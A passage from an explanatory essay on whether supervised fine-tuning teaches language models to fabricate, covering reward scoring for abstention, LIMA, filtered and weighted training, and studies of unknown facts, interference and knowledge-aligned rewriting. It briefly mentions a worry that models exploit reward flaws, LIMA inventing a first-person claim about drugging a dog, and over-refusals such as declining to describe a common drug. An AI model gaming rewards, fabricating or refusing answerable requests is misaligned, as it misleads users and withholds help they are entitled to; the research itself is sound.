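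The writer can't see p, which changes whenever developers switch to a new base model. Goldberg points out that a writer who doesn't know p can only teach a crude substitute, such as never answering questions about people. A model trained on that rule would refuse to say where Charles Darwin was born.

### Vivid details as separate bets

A model may have to guess many facts to write a lively introduction, compared with just one to answer a question about a birthplace. If the introduction contains ten details and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, it has only a 35% chance of containing no errors. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly said that long answers are rarely completely wrong and often mix true and false statements. In an extreme case, a hundred lines of code may contain one mistake.

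Details that mainly add colour need more confidence than the central facts, if mistakes in either do equal harm. If a correct detail adds g to the answer, the threshold becomes w/(w + g). With a penalty of 3, a birthplace worth 1 point needs a probability above 0.75. If "at dawn" adds only a quarter of a point, it needs more than 3/3.25, or about 0.92. A reader might forgive a wrong "at dawn" more easily than a wrong birthplace. If the penalty for "at dawn" were a quarter as large, its threshold would also be 0.75.

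The bets can also depend on one another. If one mistake makes the whole introduction worthless to a reader, the threshold applies to the chance that everything in it is right. Two details that are each 90% likely to be right have an 81% chance of both being right, which is above the 75% threshold, but a third detail lowers the chance to 73%. If the model treats its own guesses as evidence, as in the example of the boxes, one wrong birthplace can lead to several more errors.

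Demonstrations meant to teach vivid writing may end up teaching fabrication. A writer who has read a biologist's letters can put a striking true detail in every sentence, but a model that learns to include details that often, without having read the letters, has to make them up. This could happen even if the writer is careful and never invents anything.

### Letting the model find its own limits

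Schulman thought demonstrations could help teach a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, but not when to do so. He proposed teaching the model when to do these things through RL, with a reward that penalizes it more heavily for making things up.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and an abstention scores 0. On questions where the model's best guess is right 40% of the time, its guesses average −1.40, so training makes abstention more probable on similar questions. Where its best guess is right 95% of the time, guesses average 0.80, and training makes answering more probable. The grader needs only the correct answer, not the model's chance of being right, whereas the writer of a demonstration would need to know what the model knows. Developers can also reuse the questions and the scoring with the next base model, and training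 will change which questions it answers to suit what that model knows.

This works only if the model has usable information about its own uncertainty. If it represents obscure and familiar birthplaces the same way, training can't make it treat them differently. In an earlier interview on the TalkRL podcast, Schulman said that pre-training strongly favours accurate probabilities for the next token, so when a model gives a token a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. He inferred that models also have the information they need to judge whole statements. But he added that they struggle with questions at the edge of their knowledge, which would include questions about an obscure biologist.

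Later work gives this premise some support. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers and asked models how confident they were. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, and it remained useful for telling stronger answers from weaker ones. Yet the models failed to abstain even when their own confidence made abstention the better choice. Schulman wanted RL to teach models to act on this kind of information. The models tested included finished assistants such as the GPT-5 series, however, so the result doesn't show whether SFT caused the problem. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence does affect what models do.

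RL discourages guessing only if the scoring does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this scoring, shown in the first row of the table, any guess is worth making. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala makes the same criticism of later training that scores "I don't know" as an error. Schulman also had doubts about training on human comparisons, since they don't show how much better one answer is and labellers may lack the information to check a claim. For example, a labeller who has never seen the parish register might well prefer the introduction that confidently names the wrong town.

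Goldberg also notes that if a model never produces "I don't know", RL has no abstentions to reward. He suggests first teaching the phrase with some SFT, then using RL with a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for an abstention and a strongly negative score for an error. He warns that this balance is hard to get right and that the model may learn to abstain too often. *TruthRL*, a later method, follows the same plan by rewarding correct answers, penalizing false ones and treating "I don't know" as acceptable.

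Gao expected RL to improve calibration too, because overconfidence lowers reward, but he worried that models would exploit flaws in the reward. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve this, because it penalizes correcting overconfidence as much as any other change. He wanted a penalty that was small for corrections to confidence and large for other changes.

Goldberg discusses two other arguments for RL that don't depend on what the model knows. The first is that SFT favours one wording among many good ones. He finds this intuitive but unconvincing as a main reason for RL, because supervised training works well in practice. He gives more weight to the second, that RL provides negative feedback. Someone who only shows examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important ones, but a learner that tries its own answers can find out that they are wrong. For instance,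 if every biography in a dataset is of a famous person, the examples fit both the rule "always give a birthplace" and the rule "give a birthplace if you know it". A learner that guesses an obscure person's birthplace and is told the guess is wrong can rule out the first rule.

### What the argument predicts

If unfamiliar facts in demonstrations teach a model to guess, removing them should reduce fabrication. Knowledge-aligned SFT is based on this idea. It would remove the birthplace from the biologist's introduction if tests showed that the base model didn't know it, however good the writer's source was.

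The benefit should extend to questions outside the training set, because the harm is supposed to come from a general habit of answering. If developers test one base model and cut the demonstrations to fit what it knows, those demonstrations should help less with an equally capable model that knows different facts. The benefit should also be larger than that of cutting the same number of claims at random, which could itself reduce errors by making answers shorter.

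If the argument is right, a model trained on demonstrations that leave out facts it doesn't know should fabricate less than the same model trained on the originals, though it may still fabricate sometimes. Cutting those facts removes examples that encourage guessing but adds none that show the model when to abstain. Gao also regards pre-training as a very large case of behaviour cloning and points to fabrications by GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a base model may already fabricate before fine-tuning.

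## The case that good example answers are enough

Cutting unfamiliar facts from demonstrations changes the data but not the training method. Some researchers think better data could fix most of what goes wrong with SFT. The proof by Foster and colleagues supports this view, since it shows that a model that copies its writers closely enough does about as well as they do. On this view, developers who want lively, true answers should collect examples of them. They may not need many, because the base model already has most of the necessary knowledge and skill.

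### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, the best-known test of this view, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without RL or preference comparisons.

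Of these demonstrations, 400 came from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Another 150 were poems and stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 answers themselves.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RL on human feedback, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so they preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same base on 52,000 machine-written demonstrations. All of these systems are now several generations old.

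In follow-up tests on a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score from ChatGPT, the judge, by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples from the same source made no difference. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

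The crowd workers recorded only which answer was better overall, so the comparison doesn't show how often LIMA made things up. One published answer contains a clear fabrication: when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA replied that it had used Benadryl to quiet dogs before. The researchers had filtered first-person answers out of the Stack Exchange data, so LIMA may have learned to make such claims from other demonstrations or from pre-training. When a user asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin, LIMA invented a letter from the electricity company, which suited the request.

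### What later work makes of the hypothesis

A few months after LIMA, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* suggested that a base model can work well as an assistant without fine-tuning, given suitable examples in the prompt. Critics, including Lambert, replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. Part of the problem was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely.

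Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that researchers can measure. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to the model's parameters θ

The program might contain a prompt, some changes to the model's parameters, or a compressed set of training examples. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit on that length.

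They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. But models that had only been pre-trained typically needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best performance. Models with later training reached the same level with far shorter programs. So pre-training made the abilities available, and later training made them much easier to reach.

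Two features of this measure limit what we can conclude from it about LIMA. First, it counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A thousand demonstrations take up little disk space, however long their writers spent on them. Second, it needs a scoring function for every task, and the ones used for these three tasks did not grade the balance between invention and truth.

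Format can also affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that most of what it calls superficial knowledge concerned style and structure, such as opening with "To find" and working in numbered steps. A base model had given direct but sometimes wrong answers, and adding these habits made it correct more consistently. Teaching only form may therefore reduce errors, at least when the model already has what it needs to work out the answer.

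### Putting grades into the data

Human judgements shaped LIMA's training set before training began. The researchers used the top Stack Exchange answer to a question only if users' votes had given it a score of at least 10, and they picked the Reddit stories by hand. They also chose by hand when to stop training, using 50 extra prompts, because the model's answers improved even as its fit to unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse.

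A more systematic way is to fine-tune on the best of several sampled answers, as RubricHub does. *UFT* (2025) describes the version for reasoning problems, where the model writes several solutions and developers keep one that reaches the correct answer. Suppose a quarter of a model's introductions to scientists meet an editor's standard. The chance that at least one of four samples does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The chance depends heavily on how good the model already is at the request:

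| Chance that one sample is good enough | At least one of 4 | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 25% | 68% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% |

If the first row describes famous scientists and the last row obscure ones, selecting from four samples yields about five times as many usable examples for the famous scientists as for the obscure ones. The data then includes the fewest examples about the people whose lives the model is most likely to make up.

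The judge's mistakes also get into the data. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If a quarter of all samples are good, 60% of the accepted samples will be good. That is much better than 25%, but a model that imitates the accepted samples perfectly will still give a bad answer 40% of the time.

Another option is to keep more of the answers and weight each one by its grade. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the quantity to maximize as

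J = Σ μ(y) R(y) log p(y)

where μ(y) is how often answer y occurs in the data, R(y) is its grade, and p(y) is the probability the model gives it. The sum covers only answers with a positive grade. If every grade is 1, this is ordinary SFT.

For example, suppose a model's introductions are 25% vivid and true (grade 1), 50% dull and true (grade 0.6) and 25% spoiled by an invented quotation (grade 0). Weighting multiplies each share by its grade, which gives 0.25, 0.30 and 0. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly will write 45% vivid answers, 55% dull ones and no invented quotations. If developers draw new samples from this model and repeat the process, the vivid share rises to 58%, then to 70% after a third round. Progress is gradual because the weighted data never pushes the model away from dull answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* likewise says that methods without negative examples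 keep the model close to the source of its data until developers sample again.

Developers can also keep all the answers, attach a label such as "high quality" or "low quality" to each prompt, train as usual, and put the high label on every prompt when people use the model. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, high) = p(y | x) × p(high | x, y) / p(high | x)

so a model that fits the labelled data perfectly will, when given the high label, produce the same answers as one trained only on the high-quality examples. The weaker answers still serve a purpose, because they show the model what the label distinguishes. The risk lies with prompts for which no answer earned the high label. If the high-quality introductions in the data all describe famous scientists and are full of detail, asking for a high-quality introduction to an obscure one may encourage the model to invent the detail.

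None of these methods changes how SFT works on a single example, but all of them need a judge, which may be a person, a reward model, a checking program or a vote count. The judge's grades limit how well the trained model can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Imitating filtered answers as a form of RL

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why filtering works as well as it does. RL tries to maximize J, the average reward of the model's own answers. Suppose developers have only answers from some other source, such as human writers or an earlier model, which gives each answer the probability q(y). They can still express J using those answers if they weight each one by how much more or less probable the new model makes it:

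J = E_q[(p(y)/q(y)) × R(y)]

Here E_q is the average over answers from the source. For any positive number z, z is at least 1 + log z. Replacing the ratio p(y)/q(y) with this smaller quantity gives

J ≥ E_q[R(y) log p(y)] + a constant

The constant doesn't depend on the new model. If R(y) is 1 for answers that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, only the passing answers contribute to the average, so maximizing it is the same as SFT on the filtered data. Each improvement in fit to that data raises a lower bound on the model's average reward.

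The floor gets looser as the model moves away from the source. Suppose 25% of the source's answers pass, and training makes each passing answer more probable by the same factor. If the new model also passes 25% of the time, the floor is exactly 25%. If it passes 50% of the time, the floor is 42%, and if it always passes, the floor is only 60%. Training still pushes in the right direction, but the quantity it maximizes tracks the reward less closely.

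Filtering also differs from RL when a guess happens to be right. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplaces of 100 obscure people. It abstains on 50 and guesses on the other 50, getting 20 right. If the filter keeps only correct answers, the new training set contains 20 guesses and no abstentions, which teaches the model to guess every time. If the filter removes only false answers, 50 abstentions and 20 lucky guesses remain, so the share of guesses falls from 50% to 29%. Two more rounds of sampling and filtering would reduce it to 14% and then 6%. RL with a large enough penalty for wrong answers, as Schulman proposed, would discourage guessing directly, whereas the SFT loss treats the lucky guesses like any other good answer and doesn't penalize the wrong ones.

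Qin and Springenberg propose two ways to tighten the lower bound. The first draws examples in proportion to their quality scores, and the second changes the weights during training so that preferred examples count for more and more. With the second method, their model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and beat ordinary SFT on the same data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports a smaller gain, with an average of 31.86 on five mathematics benchmarks for the second method against 30.28 for ordinary SFT.

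The connection between SFT and RL is now familiar. *GFT* (2026), for example, derives SFT as a special case of RL in which the reward is zero for nearly all answers. But developers often use both. *CUA-Master* (2026) fine-tunes computer-operating agents on action sequences that have passed a check, restarting from the same base model each time it adds data, then switches to RL to get past a plateau. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on filtered samples tends to do worse than standard RL in text generation, especially in reasoning.

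### Learning to judge and learning to write

A separate reward model has no obvious benefit. Developers train it on human comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. Sampling new answers and scoring them with the reward model adds no human opinions either. This is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*, the theorem in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any.

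In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (ICLR 2026), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why training with a reward model so often outperforms training directly on the comparisons. They prove that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model.

They then compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts, using small Pythia models. Both approaches used the same human comparisons, the same starting model and the same DPO loss. In the direct approach, the model trained on the human comparisons themselves. In the other, it wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new comparison. GPT-4o judged how often the results beat human-written summaries:

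| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then DPO on comparisons from the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, DPO on human comparisons, then DPO on comparisons from the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Several obvious explanations for the advantage failed. The second and third rows used the same number of training steps, so longer training wasn't the reason. Nearly tripling the number of prompts the reward model labeled barely helped, so quantity wasn't the reason either. The advantage also persisted when all the original comparisons came from a narrow set of answers by one model.

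Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging is simpler to learn than writing. In their example of a maze, a judge needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a walker has to know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple rules than complicated ones. A reward model can therefore learn a simple standard from a limited number of comparisons, and RL then searches only for writers that do well by that standard. Direct training has to find a good writer among all possible writers with the same limited data.

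If this explanation is right, a small reward model should be able to judge a larger model's writing well enough. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and that larger reward models did no better. The advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and the researchers tested this in two ways.

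First, they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. Direct DPO then won 21.9% of the time, and further training with a reward model raised this only to 23.2%. Second, they replaced human taste with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a particular human-written summary. The reward model wasn't given that summary, so to judge well it would have had to predict what the human wrote, and a model that could predict this could also write it. Training with the reward model gave no advantage here, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for direct training.

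The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would show what a good writer does in every situation. The advantage showed no sign of vanishing as Swamy and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, which suggests that they had far less data than that would take. They don't claim to have ruled out every other factor, and their tests cover small models and one kind of writing. The tests also compare two uses of preference data, so they provide only indirect evidence about SFT, though Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to it.

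These results give some support to the view that good data is enough, because the two approaches used the same loss and differed only in the comparisons they trained on. But a judge chose the better data, and each comparison included a rejected answer, which would not have been used in SFT.

### What the view predicts

If fabrication comes from the data, developers should be able to reduce it without RL by changing the claims in the demonstrations, as in knowledge-aligned SFT. A small set of careful answers should also do better than a large set of careless ones. But LIMA's results on harmful requests give some reason for caution. Only 13 of its 1,000 demonstrations showed a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it failed more often when the intent was implicit. A model trained on a handful of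 "I don't know" demonstrations might likewise admit ignorance in obvious cases but still guess in the rest.

By Swamy and colleagues' reasoning, a learned judge's value should depend on the information it has. If the user pastes in the biologist's record, checking whether it contains a quotation is much easier than writing a lively paragraph, so the judge should help a lot. If the user gives only her name and the judge can't look her up, it has the same problem as the reward model that had no access to the human summary. The judge would need to have learned the facts of her life already, and it should offer little advantage over good examples.

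For creative writing, the prediction depends on how much easier it is to recognize a good story than to write one. If it is much easier, as the Llama 2 team assumed, imitation should do worse than training with a reward model until there are very many examples. If recognizing a good story takes nearly as much skill as writing one, imitating good writers should work about as well. Fine-tuning on one author's books is a more direct test, because the examples all come from a single skilled writer. If there are enough pages and the model fits them closely enough, readers should rate its prose about as highly as the author's own.

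## Does imitation cause fabrication, and can rewritten examples prevent it?

If the guessing argument is right, fabrication should rise and fall with the number of unfamiliar facts in the demonstrations. One group tested this in 2024, and two others extended the work in 2026. Their experiments all showed that unfamiliar facts do harm and that removing them helps, but they don't establish whether a habit of guessing causes the harm. The largest reported improvement came mostly from the model refusing more often.

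### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To run the test, researchers first have to find out which facts a model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used short factual questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database, and PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They put each question to the model after ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

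| Group | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right for some sets of examples | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
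| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Next they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and fine-tuned the model on each. They then tested it on questions about facts that weren't in the training sets, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped then, the unknown examples did almost no harm, since test accuracy was nearly the same without them. After 50 passes the model had learned all the facts in the data, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the lower the test accuracy was.

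A straight line fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy did fall 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

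The loss was larger than that average on highly known questions, for which the model's most probable answer had always been right before fine-tuning. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts for 50 passes, it answered 55.8% of these test questions correctly.

Training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6% accuracy at the best stopping point, compared with 40.5% for the more cautious choice of training only on the facts the model knew best. The model trained on "maybe known" facts was better at recalling facts it was unsure of and about as good on the ones it knew well. A developer who removes every slightly uncertain claim from the demonstrations may therefore make the model worse at using what it half knows, which probably includes the life of an obscure biologist.

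Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Out of every 100 test questions, using the half-unknown training set and the best stopping point, the results work out as follows:

| Answers to unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Training on the relabelled examples removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about seven right ones. The improvement lasted through long training, with accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer staying at 61.8%. So demonstrations can teach a model something about when to abstain, if developers first test that particular model and match the abstentions to the results. Testing addresses Schulman's objection that writers don't know what the model knows.

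The study used one model and one-line answers, so it doesn't show what happens in a whole biography.

### Learned guessing or damaged memories

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned a general habit of answering without grounds. This would explain why learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question they had kept out of training, although the slope was smaller (−3.0 instead of −8.3). For example, training on unknown facts about places made the model worse at naming company founders.

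Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They argue that writing new facts into a model's parameters damages old facts stored in a similar way. Gekhman worked on both papers.

Most of their experiments used Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, showed the same pattern with smaller losses of 11 to 12 points.

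They then looked for a way to learn the new facts without this loss. Their best method was *self-distillation*, which works in three steps:

1. Train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on all the facts, with a penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities move away from the teacher's.

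The loss becomes

L = SFT loss + λ × KL(teacher, model)

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero when they are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly the teacher holds the model back, and Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how a model can learn a new answer under this loss. Suppose the training question asks which country the invented town of Bergadena is in, and the demonstrated answer is Greece. The teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.4 and Greece 0.1. Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of Greece towards 1 and the others towards 0. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when Greece has 0.55, Italy 0.25 and Spain 0.20. Greece is now the most probable answer, so the model has learned the fact, but the ratio of Italy to Spain is still 5 to 4.

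With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts fell only about two points from its peak, to 91%, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, against 95% under ordinary SFT. Limiting how far the parameters could move worked much less well. Self-distillation protected old facts by preserving how the leftover probability was split among the likely alternatives, which the SFT loss ignores. In a follow-up test, a penalty on the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked almost as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens did nothing useful.

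### A million invented places

The main evidence for interference comes from an experiment in which Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned each one a real country. Half of the experiment used names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena). The other half used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the kind of answer and the training procedure were the same in both halves.

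The model learned every invented fact, whether the places had name-like labels or random identifiers. After it learned a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop stayed between zero and four points however many facts it learned. If the forgetting came from a lack of space, the two sets should have done similar harm, because a million identifiers should take up as much space as a million names. The same is true if it came from a general habit of answering, because both sets contained only unknown facts with confident answers.

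The researchers also tried two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 places of each kind:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on real places |
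|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that looks up an answer from the representation of a name. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for every other name towards Greece, in proportion to how similar that name's representation is to Bergadena's. Milan's is very similar, so if many invented towns push on it, the model may stop saying that Milan is in Italy. By a rough formula, the risk of forgetting a fact grows with

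S = number of new facts × average squared similarity to the old one

and falls with how confident the model was of the old fact.

This account gets the order of the four rows right but not the sizes. Putting the measured similarities directly into the formula gives an S of at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for ten thousand name-like places. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative and claim only that it predicts the order.

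Interference also occurs with ordinary fine-tuning data. The researchers trained the same small model on 15,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and tested it on 229 facts it had known well. Accuracy fell from a peak of 87% to 80% under ordinary SFT, and ended at 85% with self-distillation. Another language model judged the self-distilled model's answers to general requests to be about as good as the ordinary SFT model's.

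### What the interference result leaves untested

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. This makes sense for studying forgetting, but it leaves out the case that worried Schulman and Goldberg. If a model never knew the biologist's birthplace, the measurements are the same whether it names a town or admits ignorance. The training data in these experiments also contained no abstentions for the model to imitate.

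The random identifiers are also weaker evidence against learned guessing than they appear. A model could learn to guess about strings that look like Loc_fcfb46ee and still behave normally when given the name of a city, because learned habits often depend on context. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask the model about identifiers that were not in the training data and see whether it named a country anyway.

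So interference is a well-supported explanation for why a model loses facts it had learned. Gekhman and colleagues attributed the effect on new kinds of question to habit, but interference may explain it, because an unfamiliar place name can resemble the name of a company's founder. Interference doesn't explain why a model would invent a life story for someone who doesn't appear in its training data.

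The experiments also show a risk of knowledge-aligned SFT. Training only on highly known facts protected other highly known facts, but accuracy on weakly known ones fell from around 16% to below 5%. Training on the full mixture, which included unknown facts, left that accuracy at 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only easy recall makes harder-to-recall facts less accessible. This fits the earlier finding that "maybe known" facts make the best training data.

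### Rewriting answers to fit the model

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested knowledge-aligned SFT on longer answers, including biographies. They took 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of crowd-sourced conversations, and trained Qwen 3 4B on several versions of those answers.

Their main method, *Recall Rewrite*, uses a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to edit the demonstrations:

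1. GPT-5 mini breaks an answer into single claims and marks those that need factual or procedural knowledge. Opinions and reasoning from the prompt always stay in.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each marked claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.
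6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the whole answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

For example, one demonstration correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten of its answers, the base model instead gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy combined. The rewritten demonstration defines dark matter and leaves out the percentage. The method tests only whether this particular model can recall a claim, not whether the claim is true.

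About 79% of the knowledge claims passed. The typical rewritten answer kept 97% of its length, and 302 of the answers became refusals.

Becker and colleagues compared this with three other ways of making the data. *FLAME* (Lin et al., 2024) replaces human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own, on the assumption that these will stay within the model's knowledge. *UNIT* (Wu et al., 2025) keeps the human answers but cuts claims that the base model assigns a low probability. Becker and colleagues' own method, *Evidence Rewrite*, starts with the base model's answers and removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

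They tested each trained model on 500 requests for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and on 500 requests from WildHalu, a set of varied topics such as computing, finance and culture. Another model split the answers into claims, and GPT-4o mini checked each claim against retrieved text. The false claims in these tables follow from the true ones and the published percentages:

| Biographies | Refusals | True claims | False claims (approx.) | FActScore |
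|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 76.4 |

| WildHalu | Refusals | True claims | False claims (approx.) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 74.4 |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 | 74.4 |
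| UNIT | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 79.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 | 78.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.1 |

Three of the four methods reduced false claims. FLAME didn't, apparently because a base model also makes things up, and training on its made-up claims reinforces them.

### How refusals raise the score

*FActScore* is the percentage of an answer's claims that are true, averaged over all answers. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as 100% true, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

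This matters most for the biographies, where Recall Rewrite raised the score from 34.1 to 76.4. The model refused 252 of the 500 requests, and each refusal counted as 100, so the 248 biographies it did write must have averaged about 52. Those biographies also covered easier people. On the same 248 people, the standard model's biographies averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, while the Recall Rewrite model's averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims therefore rose from 49% to 56%, which is a real gain but much smaller than the 42-point rise in the score.

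Most of the Recall Rewrite model's refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people it refused to describe, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the standard model described a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision, and only one of its 22 claims was true. The Recall Rewrite model said it couldn't answer. Its refusals were less accurate on WildHalu. For instance, it refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 of the standard model's claims about the drug were correct.

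Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim does, as with the abstention threshold. On the biographies, Recall Rewrite produced about 2,500 fewer true claims and about 7,000 fewer false ones than standard SFT, so it is worthwhile even if a false claim does only half as much harm as a true one does good. On WildHalu, it produced about 1,900 fewer true claims and about 1,300 fewer false ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good.

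UNIT did better in this comparison than its FActScore suggests. Without teaching the model to refuse, it avoided about 2,900 false claims in the biographies and 600 on WildHalu, while the number of true claims hardly changed. For a user who wants a lively introduction to a scientist, this may be more useful than a refusal.

The scores also leave out some fabrications, because the checker sets aside any claim that the retrieved text neither confirms nor contradicts. A made-up saying attributed to an obscure biologist would often be set aside, so it would not count against the model.

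### The effect of refusals in the training data

Two further experiments help separate the effect of removing unknown claims from the effect of adding refusals.

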